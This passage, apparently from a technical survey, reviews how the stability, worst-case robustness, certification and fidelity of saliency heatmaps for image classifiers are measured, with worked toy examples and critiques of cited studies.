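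Theoretical evidence also suggests that the network contributes to the measured instability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper limit on the Lipschitz ratio for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME. The limit rises with the network's steepest gradient, so the same method can look less stable on a steeper network. The limit falls as the method uses more noise. For max(a, b), SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives roughly (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53), which lowers the ratio from 100 to 5.6.

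*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports a relatively high sensitivity for its own method, Greedy-AS, which looks for the pixels where the smallest change flips the prediction. It suggests that here too the sensitivity may come from the network, and that a network with a less sensitive decision boundary would reduce it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether a heatmap should follow the model's jumps depends on what the heatmap is for. Someone debugging a classifier needs to see every influence, including background noise that matters in one image and not in the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images needs the evidence that the classifier uses consistently, so the map should be more stable than the model. For max(a, b), the first person should want (1, 0) and the second might prefer (½, ½).

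### Taking the model's reaction into account

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes. They divide the percentage change in the map by one of three quantities:

relative instability = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(D, c)

The small constant c prevents division by zero. The measures use only copies whose predicted class is unchanged. Higher values mean less stable maps.

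| Measure | D |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | percentage change in the image, ‖(x − x′) / x‖ |
| Relative representation stability | percentage change in the activity of a hidden layer, ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖ |
| Relative output stability | change in the logits, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ |

The representation version covers cases where a network reaches the same answer through different neurons. If the hidden activity changes a lot, the map can also change more without being rated less stable. The output version is for testers who can't look inside the network.

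Agarwal and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, including a random control, on three data sets about credit risk, bail and income. They made 50 altered copies of each of 100 examples per data set. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output versions of the measure, beating the other methods by 12.7% on average.

They did not test images, where percentage changes often require dividing by zero. A black pixel has a value of 0, and so do many heatmap entries, such as the second entry in (1, 0). A program has to replace these zeros with some small number, which can then dominate the result. Relative output stability also gives a worse result on the max(a, b) example. The score does not change, so the measure divides by c and becomes enormous even though both maps are correct.

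A different measure handles this example well. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, treat each heatmap as a set of slopes and use it to predict the score at the midpoint m between the two images:

Eₓ(m) = f(x) + φ(x)ᵀ(m − x)

LSS(x) = max |Eₓ(m) − Eₓ′(m)| / ‖x − x′‖

This is called local surrogate stability (LSS), and lower is better. For max(a, b), the midpoint is (0.495, 0.495). Both correct maps predict a score of 0.495 there, so LSS is 0. If a method wrongly gave (1, 0) for both images, the predictions would be 0.495 and 0.505, and LSS would be 0.71, even though the Lipschitz ratio would be a perfect 0. A blank map also gets an LSS of 0 on this pair, because the score is the same in both images, so the test needs some copies whose score changes.

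Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the two measures on 50 photos, using a ResNet50 and 50 random copies per photo. They included a trivial control, Fake-CAM, which returns the same map for every photo, with a value of 1 almost everywhere. Fake-CAM had a perfect Lipschitz ratio of 0.00 but the worst LSS, at 3.70, compared with 0.59 for the worst real method. Part of this gap is probably due to scale. LSS in effect treats Fake-CAM's values as slopes of 1 for nearly every pixel, and a constant map with tiny values would score much better. LSS therefore suits gradient maps, whose values are slopes, better than maps that only mark where the evidence is.

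### Comparing only images with similar scores

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, change which copies count as similar. They require the copy to be close to the original both in its pixels and in the logit of the predicted class. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the maps of such images:

OSR(x) = E_x′ [ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ], where |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

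A noise experiment on one image supports this. Changing each pixel value by up to 0.05 made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06, it misclassified 85%. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept their class, although all were numerically close to the original. A heatmap should change if the network's classification changes, so a test that includes misclassified copies partly measures the network. However, one image isn't enough to establish how common this is.

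Random noise rarely yields suitable copies, so Kiourti and colleagues trained a small image generator for each test image. Training took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photo and about three minutes for a chest X-ray. The researchers then compared attribution methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three data sets. Integrated Gradients ranked last by average sensitivity on the good CIFAR-10 network (83.9% accurate) and fourth on the bad one (56.9%). Guided Backprop ranked third by the same measure on the good X-ray network and last on the bad one. The methods' ranking by OSR was the same on both networks for every data set.

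Kiourti and colleagues take this as a sign that OSR measures the attribution method and not the network. But the order could also stay constant because OSR uses the raw distance between maps, which gives methods that produce small values good scores on any network.

They also define a similar logit loosely, allowing a difference of up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150. Their printed formula for training the generator penalises copies whose logit is too close to the original's, which is the reverse of the definition but may be a misprint. Even a strict limit wouldn't solve the blame problem. The two images in the max(a, b) example have exactly the same score, so OSR would still count the jump between their two correct maps as a fault.

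### How to compare two heatmaps

All the measures so far except LSS use the distance between two maps. Other comparisons can give the opposite result. Suppose a heatmap gives the head, body, grass and sky in a dog photo the values 0.60, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.09. One alteration swaps the last two values. Another changes the map to 0.30, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.20. The first alteration moves the map by 0.03 and the second by 0.35, so by distance the map is more stable under the first. But the rank correlation with the original is 0.8 after the first alteration and 1 after the second.

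Top-k overlap compares only the k most important pixels in each map. It is the number of pixels in the top k of both maps divided by the number in the top k of at least one. If two maps share 50 of their top 100 pixels, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure ignores how far apart pixels are, so a hot spot that moves slightly can score as badly as one that moves to the opposite corner.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps in small windows:

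SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂))

In each window, μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two maps, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high if the maps rise and fall together. c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The score is averaged over all windows and is 1 for identical maps. A window where both maps are flat and equally bright also scores close to 1, so two maps with large empty areas score as similar even if their hot spots differ.

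### Rotation, brightness and compression

Real images undergo changes other than noise. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them sideways by 20 pixels, brightened them by half, added noise, and applied strong JPEG compression. They used four networks and about 70,000 images from three data sets. They compared heatmaps only when the network predicted the same class for the original and altered images, so that a method wasn't penalized for a changed prediction.

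The table shows their average results on ImageNet. GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. The study reports rank correlation on a scale where unrelated maps get 0.5. This makes weak correlations look moderate, so the table converts the values back to the usual scale.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
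| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM ranks first in every column, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure. LIME is far less stable than Integrated Gradients by structural similarity, slightly less stable by rank correlation and slightly more stable by top-100 overlap. An overlap of 0.06 means the two maps share only about 11 of their 100 highest values.

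Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also conclude that rotation and shifting disturb heatmaps more than changes in brightness or noise. Their average stability score, the mean of the three comparisons, was 0.497 for geometric changes, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. But they did not rotate or shift the maps back before comparing them. If the dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a correct heatmap moves with it, and the comparison counts this as instability. Leaving out this step also favours Grad-CAM, whose cells are 32 pixels wide on most of the networks in this study, so a 20-pixel shift moves its map by less than one cell.

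The number of usable pairs is also unclear. In one table, no combination of network and data set kept its prediction for more than 0.6% of shifted images, 9.0% of brightened images or 11.7% of compressed images. Even with the highest rates given for rotation and noise, the average for ImageNet could be at most 41%, but another table gives 63.3%. The networks for COCO also had a new, untrained output layer, so their predictions meant little. Grad-CAM's large lead is plausible because coarse maps can't show small changes, but the comparison between types of change needs to be repeated with realigned maps.

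### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found a way to tell whether a change in the heatmap comes from the network or the attribution method. They add the same constant m to every image and adjust the network to cancel the shift exactly. A neuron in the first layer computes wᵀx + b, where w are its weights and b is a fixed number called the bias. If x becomes x + m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm keeps the neuron's output the same. The later layers are therefore unchanged too, so any change in the heatmap must come from the attribution method.

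Shifting the pixel values can change a heatmap even when the classifier's score stays the same. For example, the toy classifier 3x₁ + 2x₂ gives the image (0.1, 0.9) a score of 2.1. Subtracting 1 from each pixel gives (−0.9, −0.1), and adding a bias of 5 restores the score. The gradient map is (3, 2) both times, but the gradient multiplied by the pixel values changes from (0.3, 1.8) to (−2.7, −0.2). The two pixels that seemed to support the score now seem to count against it.

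Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a digit classifier, changing the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop each gave the same map for both ranges. LRP and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values failed. Integrated Gradients passed with a black reference image but failed with a reference of all zeros. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

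The failure of the zero reference is partly a matter of definition. In the new pixel range, 0 means white instead of black, so Integrated Gradients correctly compares each image with a white one instead of a black one. When a checkerboard pattern was added to every image instead of a uniform value, the black reference failed too, and the pattern appeared in the heatmaps. Adding the same checkerboard to the reference would have kept the heatmaps unchanged. The test therefore exposes a real risk in setting the reference to zero without checking what zero means in the data, but the remedy is to transform the reference together with the image.

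### Running the same method twice

Tests of run-to-run consistency keep the image and the model fixed. The simplest is to run a sampling method such as LIME many times and average the distance between the maps.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, turn such a distance into an index between 0 and 1:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the average distance between the original map and the maps after a small change, and an index of 1 means no difference. Sengupta and colleagues apply the index to changes such as noise, duplicated features and successive versions of a network during training. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, it was 0.992 under noise, 0.812 for duplicated features and 0.987 across training versions. The same formula would work for repeated runs.

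These high numbers depend on the units of the map. An index of 0.992 corresponds to a distance of 0.008. Multiplying all the maps by 100 would raise the distance to 0.8 and lower the index to 0.56, although the maps would be no less consistent.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, avoid this problem by asking how far the ranking of features can be trusted. They run the method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of the values that each feature receives. For two features with distributions p and q, the separability is

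d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The separability of two features is 0 if their distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap, and rescaling the maps does not affect it. A ranking is k-stable if every pair among the top k features has a separability of at least a chosen threshold, usually 0.9. The reported k is the largest for which this holds.

Suppose repeated LIME runs on a dog photo give the head an average value of 0.50, the body 0.30, the grass 0.25 and the sky 0.05, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.05. The separability of head and body is 0.98, but that of body and grass is only 0.55, so k = 2. The head reliably ranks above the body, but the body and grass often trade places, so the head and body are not reliably the top two. To test whether a group of features reliably ranks at the top, Conti and colleagues have a second version, which compares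 every feature inside the group with every feature outside it. Here the head alone would pass, as would the head, body and grass together, but not the head and body.

One study tested LIME, SHAP and two other methods on four tabular data sets. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for all inputs in two of the data sets, 96% in the third and 74% in the fourth. In the first two, SHAP gave practically the same values every time because it drew so many samples. That result may not carry over to photos, where an explanation can involve a hundred superpixels and the number of possible subsets is far larger.

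Consistency also depends on how much computation is used. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so LIME would need about seven times as many masks to separate the body from the grass in the dog photo. A fair comparison between two sampling methods therefore uses the same number of network calls for each.

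## How much can a worst-case image change alter a heatmap?

A worst-case test measures robustness by a deliberate search. Among all images that differ only slightly from the original and keep its predicted class, the tester looks for the one whose heatmap differs most:

W(x) = max D(φ(x), φ(x′)), over all x′ with |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i and the same predicted class

D is any measure of how much two heatmaps differ, such as the share of the top 1,000 pixels that changes. The radius ε is the most any colour value may change. Unlike max-sensitivity, this definition requires the predicted class to stay the same.

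### What the first searches found

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou ran this test in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) on 512 ImageNet photos that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image. People can hardly see the difference between the original and altered photos at a radius of 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

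Even randomly raising or lowering every value by 8 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels among the top 1,000 for all three methods. Deliberate searches reduced the overlap and the rank correlation much further. Integrated Gradients heatmaps were the hardest to alter. In a photo of a trailer truck, a search moved the focus of all three heatmaps from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the network's classification of "trailer truck".

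The overlap figure overstates the effect of the random changes. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes rearranged the hot pixels locally but left the overall shape of the map much the same, whereas the searches moved the whole map. The distance that the map's centre of mass moved was the measure that best matched the visible change.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for slight changes to an ImageNet photo that would give it the heatmap of a second ImageNet photo chosen in advance. In one example, a photo of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. They tested six methods on the network VGG-16, with 100 images per method: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which adds learned patterns to the backward pass.

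The new heatmaps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. The predicted class never changed, and the network's output typically moved by about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks. Dombrowski and colleagues reported how similar the altered photos were to the originals, rather than fixing a radius. Their experiment therefore shows how completely a tiny change can replace a heatmap, but not how the effect grows with the size of the change.

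### Why the gradient can turn so quickly

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this fragility geometrically. For images of two pixels, all the images with the same score form a curve, like a contour line on a hiking map. For real photos, they form a surface in a space with many dimensions. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is perpendicular to the contour. Moving along the contour leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient turns where the contour bends.

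Suppose the contour is a circle with a radius of 10. Moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 0.1/10 = 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. If the radius is 0.1, the same move turns the gradient by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. This changes a gradient map of (1, 0) to (0.54, 0.84), so the second pixel ranks first even though the score hasn't changed.

Curvature is the rate of this turning, and it limits how much the map can change:

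‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ λ × d(x, x′) ≤ βC × d(x, x′)

Here n is the gradient map rescaled to length 1, λ is the strongest curvature in the area, and d is the distance between the two images along the contour. C depends on the network's weights, and β depends on how sharply its units switch on. If the contour is folded, d can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two nearly identical images can have very different maps.

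In a network of ReLUs, the contours consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite. The earlier example max(a, b) has such a corner between (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), which is why the gradient map jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Replacing each ReLU with a smoother function, softplus, rounds the corners:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

The slope of softplus changes by at most β/4 per unit of input, so the network's gradient changes more slowly when β is smaller. For example, we can write max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) and replace the ReLU with softplus. With β = 100, the two maps are (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73). With β = 10, they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52).

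Dombrowski and colleagues therefore suggest computing the heatmap on a softplus copy of the network, with β around 1, and leaving the classifier unchanged. This recovered the original heatmaps of altered photos, and searches for image changes that would alter the smoothed heatmaps were less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 gradient computations instead of one. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also reports a lower max-sensitivity for SmoothGrad (about 0.73) than for Integrated Gradients (1.20) or plain gradients (1.45).

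The proof covers only gradient maps, so the evidence for LRP and the other methods is experimental. The proof also assumes that the gradient never gets too small, because the gradient's direction can change abruptly where the score is nearly flat. Strictly speaking, the smoothed heatmap explains the softplus copy, whose score differs somewhat from the original network's.

Heatmaps of large images may be more fragile because many tiny changes add up. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron. If it weighs n colour values equally and its weight vector has length 1, changing every value by ε in the right direction moves the neuron's input by ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 photo, √n is about 55; for a photo of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 388. This fits their finding that heatmaps were harder to alter on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

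A single neuron's gradient is always a multiple of the same weights, so changing the image makes all the values in the heatmap grow or shrink in proportion and leaves the ranking of pixels the same. The ranking can change only when the influence of several neurons shifts relative to each other.

### Failed searches and guaranteed limits

A search for a worst-case image gives only a lower limit on fragility. If it finds an image whose heatmap keeps only 20% of the original top pixels, the worst case is at least that bad. If it finds no such image, a better search still might. For example, the gradient map of max(a, b) at (0.50, 0.40) stays at exactly (1, 0) under very small changes, but flips to (0, 1) once the second pixel becomes the brighter one. A search that relies on gradual changes in the map has none to follow before the flip, so it can fail where the map changes most abruptly.

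Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, argue that finding the true worst case is probably infeasible for most modern classifiers. They instead calculate a certificate, a number of top pixels guaranteed to stay in the top group under any change within the radius. The true worst case lies between this guarantee and the worst change found by a search. The guarantee also covers changes that future search methods might find, but the certified number may be far lower than the number of pixels that would actually stay.

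Their certificate relies on randomised smoothing, a technique for which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved a tight guarantee for predictions. As in SmoothGrad, the tester averages the heatmaps of many copies of the image with normally distributed noise. A slight change to the image shifts this cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the average can't jump. If a pixel's values lie between 0 and 1 and average z, then for any image within distance ρ the average is at least

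Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − ρ/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. A plus sign instead of the minus gives the upper limit. For example, let σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.10. A pixel that averages 0.9 can't fall below 0.73, and one that averages 0.3 can't rise above 0.56, so the first always outranks the second.

The main drawback is the number of noisy copies required. With 50 copies, a common number for SmoothGrad, the sampling error is so large that two pixels must differ by at least 0.79 on a scale of 0 to 1 before the certificate can separate them. Even with 8,192 copies, SmoothGrad's certificates on ImageNet were practically useless, so Levine and colleagues set the highest values in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. This produced useful guarantees for a ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.03.

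That radius limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. It is so small that at most 58 of a photo's 150,528 colour values can change by a single brightness level. Changing every value by 8 levels, as in the SqueezeNet experiment, gives a length of about 12, or 400 times the certified radius. The certificate therefore does not contradict the searches. Levine and colleagues also note that their certificate appears loose for the larger changes they tested by search.

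### Certifying individual pixels

An overlap certificate gives one number per photo and doesn't show which pixels are secure. Later work such as *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) also compares whole maps. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately. The method makes a heatmap for each noisy copy of the photo and marks the top K% of pixels in each heatmap. A pixel counts as reliably important if it is in the top K% in more than 75% of the copies, and as reliably unimportant if it is outside the top K% in more than 75%. Otherwise the method gives no guarantee for that pixel.

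The certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10

For any image within this distance, the pixel still falls in the same group in most noisy copies. The shares are estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The formula guarantees only this majority, although Anani and colleagues write that the certified label itself stays the same. The share can fall from 75% to just over 50%, in which case the pixel would not qualify for a certificate in the altered image.

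The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, with 100 noisy copies of each of 100 photos. Among heatmaps computed for the input pixels, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the other gradient-based methods had almost none. Coarser maps computed at the networks' last spatial layer were generally more robust. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the photos were ones that two of the networks classified with high confidence.

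RISE's robustness takes a lot of computation. RISE used 6,000 masks per heatmap, so 100 noisy copies of one photo require 600,000 network calls. Stricter guarantees need more copies. When Anani and colleagues required 95% agreement instead of 75%, 100 copies were too few to certify any pixels.

Useless maps can also have a high share of certified pixels. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop scored very well at the last layer of ResNet-18 because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. Random noise can score well too. With K = 5%, a pixel in a new random map falls outside the top group 95% of the time, so with enough copies the method would certify every pixel as unimportant. The share of pixels certified as important is more informative, though a map that never changes would get a perfect score on that measure too.

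### Who or what is at fault?

Some of the measured fragility comes from how strictly heatmaps are compared. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, object that top-k overlap ignores how far a top pixel moves. They instead count a pixel as kept if it lies in a small window around one of the other map's top pixels. For Integrated Gradients on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, overlap after a worst-case search was near 40% by the standard measure and above 90% with a 3 × 3 pixel window.

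This window is very generous for such small images. The comparison used the top 100 of only 784 pixels, so two unrelated random maps would score about 70% with the window, compared with 13% without it. In a larger photo of a flower, the window raised the overlap from 14% to only 25% or 37%, depending on which map's top pixels it surrounded. The strictness of top-k overlap also can't explain the dog image with the cat's heatmap, because Dombrowski and colleagues measured that match by structural similarity, correlation and squared error instead.

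Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the heatmap's fragility to the network, because a gradient map gives the correct slope both before and after the image changes. Kiourti and colleagues agree that searches for worst-case changes largely measure the network's weakness, so their own test compares only images with similar logits. But similar outputs do not guarantee similar heatmaps. Dombrowski and colleagues could still choose the heatmap while keeping the network's output almost constant.

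How much a heatmap can be altered also depends on the attribution method. On the same network, Integrated Gradients was harder to alter than plain gradients, and smoothed maps were harder to alter than unsmoothed ones. How people read the map matters too, because a correct gradient map shaped like a cat would still mislead anyone who took it for the network's evidence for "dog".

When a heatmap changes, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies with the heatmap or the network. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) shows a lung cancer patient's chest X-ray with and without added watermarks. The network detects the cancer in both images, but the heatmap moves to the watermarks. Jyoti and colleagues call the heatmap not robust, yet they also take the change as a sign that the network relies on the watermarks, in which case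 the heatmap would be correct to highlight them.

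## Is a stable heatmap also a faithful one?

Suppose an attribution method ignores the network and returns the same heatmap for every image. Its max-sensitivity, the largest change found in the heatmap when an image is changed slightly, is 0, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues point out that this constant heatmap is optimal by every measure of this kind, although it contains no information about the image.

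The constant map doesn't always come last in a fidelity test. In the earlier four-patch example, a constant map with a value of 0.2 for each patch has an infidelity (the mean squared gap between predicted and actual drops in the score) of 0.035. The map (0.40, 0.39, 0.38, 0.37) ranks the patches correctly but has a worse infidelity of 0.065.

Some researchers nevertheless expect stability and fidelity to go together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. The constant map shows that stability doesn't guarantee fidelity, but large instability can be evidence that a map is wrong.

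### When instability proves an error

Suppose a heatmap of a dog photo predicts that removing the head will lower the score by 0.6. After a faint change to the photo, the new heatmap predicts a drop of only 0.1. If the actual drop differs by at most 0.1 between the two photos, the errors of the two predictions add up to at least 0.4. At least one prediction is therefore off by 0.2 or more, giving an infidelity of at least 0.04 for that removal.

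Yeh and colleagues prove a general version:

worst infidelity nearby ≥ ((A − B − B′) / 2)²

A is the most that the map's predictions change within a small radius. B is the most that the network's score changes for the intact photo, and B′ is the same for the photo with the part removed. The limit is informative only if A is larger than B + B′, meaning that the map's predictions can change by more than the two score changes combined.

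### The map with the least infidelity

For a given set of removals, the map with the lowest infidelity is the solution to a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to data points. The tester looks for the pixel values that best predict the observed drops:

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

For the earlier network, a dog's head or body alone is enough. Suppose the tester removes the head, the body or both, each a third of the time. The drops are 0, 0 and 0.8. The map with the lowest infidelity gives each part 0.27, so it predicts the wrong drop for every removal. Its infidelity is 0.071, compared with 0.107 for the map (0.4, 0.4) and 0.213 for a blank one.

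The formula can distinguish between pixels only if the removals vary enough. If the tester always removes both parts together, any two values that add up to 0.8 score equally well.

The least-squares map is not always stable. Yeh and colleagues built a version for removing squares, and on ImageNet it had the lowest infidelity but also the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33. Sampling error may have contributed, since they estimated thousands of values from 20,000 random removals. On handwritten digits, the same kind of map was best on both measures.

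### Why smoothing can improve both

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and the same averaging can smooth any other kind of heatmap. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed map's max-sensitivity is at most the average max-sensitivity of the original maps at the noisy copies. A small shift in the image shifts every copy equally, so the change in the smoothed map is the average of the changes in the individual maps. Changes in different directions partly cancel, so the size of this average change can't exceed the average size of the individual changes.

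Smoothing can make the map for an individual image less stable, because the comparison is with the image's neighbourhood rather than the image itself. For a two-pixel image (a, b) = (0.60, 0.40) with score max(a, b), the gradient map stays at (1, 0) when each pixel changes by up to 0.05, so its max-sensitivity is 0. With a noise level of 0.1, the smoothed map moves from (0.92, 0.08) to (0.76, 0.24) when the image changes to (0.55, 0.45), so its max-sensitivity is 0.23.

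The second result concerns infidelity:

INFD(smoothed map) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the original maps at the noisy copies

The smoothed map's error for a removal is the average of the errors that the copies' maps make about the original image. Errors in opposite directions cancel, and C₂ is the largest share of the squared error that can remain. It is 1 if all the maps err in the same way and close to 0 if their errors mostly cancel.

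But each copy's infidelity depends on that copy's drops, which may differ from the original image's. C₁ is the square of this difference relative to the square of the maps' errors. If C₁ is 0.01 and C₂ is 0.5, the smoothed map's infidelity is at most 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, of the neighbourhood average. If C₁ is 0.16, C₂ must be below 0.2 to guarantee any improvement.

Yeh and colleagues state the condition as C₁ ≤ 1/√2, about 0.71. This limit is too high, because the denominator is zero at C₁ = 0.25 and negative above it. The guarantee therefore holds only if the network's response to removals barely changes between the noisy copies and the maps' errors fluctuate around that response.

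Their experiments support the theorem, although the gain in fidelity is sometimes tiny. On digits, SmoothGrad lowered the max-sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, for gradients multiplied by pixel values, max-sensitivity roughly halved, but infidelity fell by only about 0.01. When they increased the smoothing radius on digits from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

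### What smoothing can hide

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) argue that a method can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad. They also report supporting experiments with six attribution methods and four network architectures.

This result doesn't contradict the smoothing theorem, because the two use different kinds of fidelity. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024), Tan and Tian's measure amounts, under certain settings, to how closely a map matches the gradient. A plain gradient map is then perfect by definition, so smoothing cannot improve it. Yeh and colleagues instead test how well a map predicts the effect of larger changes to the image.

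An example from Yeh and colleagues shows that which of two heatmaps is more faithful can depend on the size of the change in the input. They constructed a score from two values, a and b, with alternating bands in which only a or only b affects the score. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the score is 16 and the gradient map is (1, 0). Raising b by 4 raises the score to 18, but the gradient map predicts no change. Smoothing the gradient over a very wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts the rise of 2. If b rises by only 0.05, the score stays at 16, as the gradient map predicts, while the smoothed map wrongly predicts a small rise.

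Tadesse and colleagues note that an explanation can be as faithful, robust, smooth and simple as possible all at once only if the model's gradient is the same everywhere, which means the model is linear. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂, the gradient map is (3, 2) for every image, so it is correct for the explanation to give the same map every time.

The graininess of an image classifier's gradient maps may be real information about the classifier. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with smoother or sharper versions of the ReLU (*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, 2025). They measured the graininess of each map by its expected frequency, which is higher when more of the map consists of fine detail. The sharper versions produced grainier maps on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset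 of ImageNet). The grain therefore came at least partly from the networks, and smoothing a map hides it without changing the network.

Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting difference in expected frequency the explanation gap. A small gap does not prove fidelity, because two maps can be equally grainy but highlight different parts of the image.

Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. *The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) compared gradient maps from an ordinary classifier with maps from one trained to ignore adversarial noise. The maps differed clearly, but several denoising methods made them look about 1.5 times more similar. Someone choosing between the classifiers could conclude from the smoothed maps that both rely on much the same evidence.

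Whether smoothing makes a heatmap more faithful also depends on how fidelity is measured. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly reduced the fidelity of some maps by traditional measures but greatly increased it by "robust" measures that the paper introduced.

### A stable map that misses the evidence

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, give an example of heatmaps with high stability but poor fidelity. They trained four kinds of network, three times each, to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using about 173,000 labelled wafer maps in nine classes. They then tested each network's heatmaps on 594 images in total. They used Grad-CAM to make the heatmaps for three of the networks and attention rollout for the fourth, the vision transformer ViT-Tiny.

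To measure stability, they rotated, shifted or added noise to each image five times and computed the cosine similarity between the original heatmap and each new one, where 1 means the same pattern. The table shows the averages, along with deletion scores, where lower is better. The last two columns come from one training run per network.

| Network and usual map | Stability | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blur fill | RISE map instead, zero fill |
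|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.891 | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.834 | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.893 | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.845 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |

DenseNet121 had the highest median stability, about 0.99, compared with 0.93 for ViT-Tiny. Its average is lower mainly because Grad-CAM returned all-zero maps for some defect-free wafers, which reduced the similarity to about zero. On most other wafers, the heatmap's hot spot was in one of the lower corners wherever the defect was. The heatmap was therefore nearly constant, which explains the high stability.

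The stability test also favours such maps, because Jia and colleagues did not realign the heatmaps after rotating and shifting the images. They acknowledge that ViT-Tiny's median may be lower because its maps are more closely tied to the defect's location.

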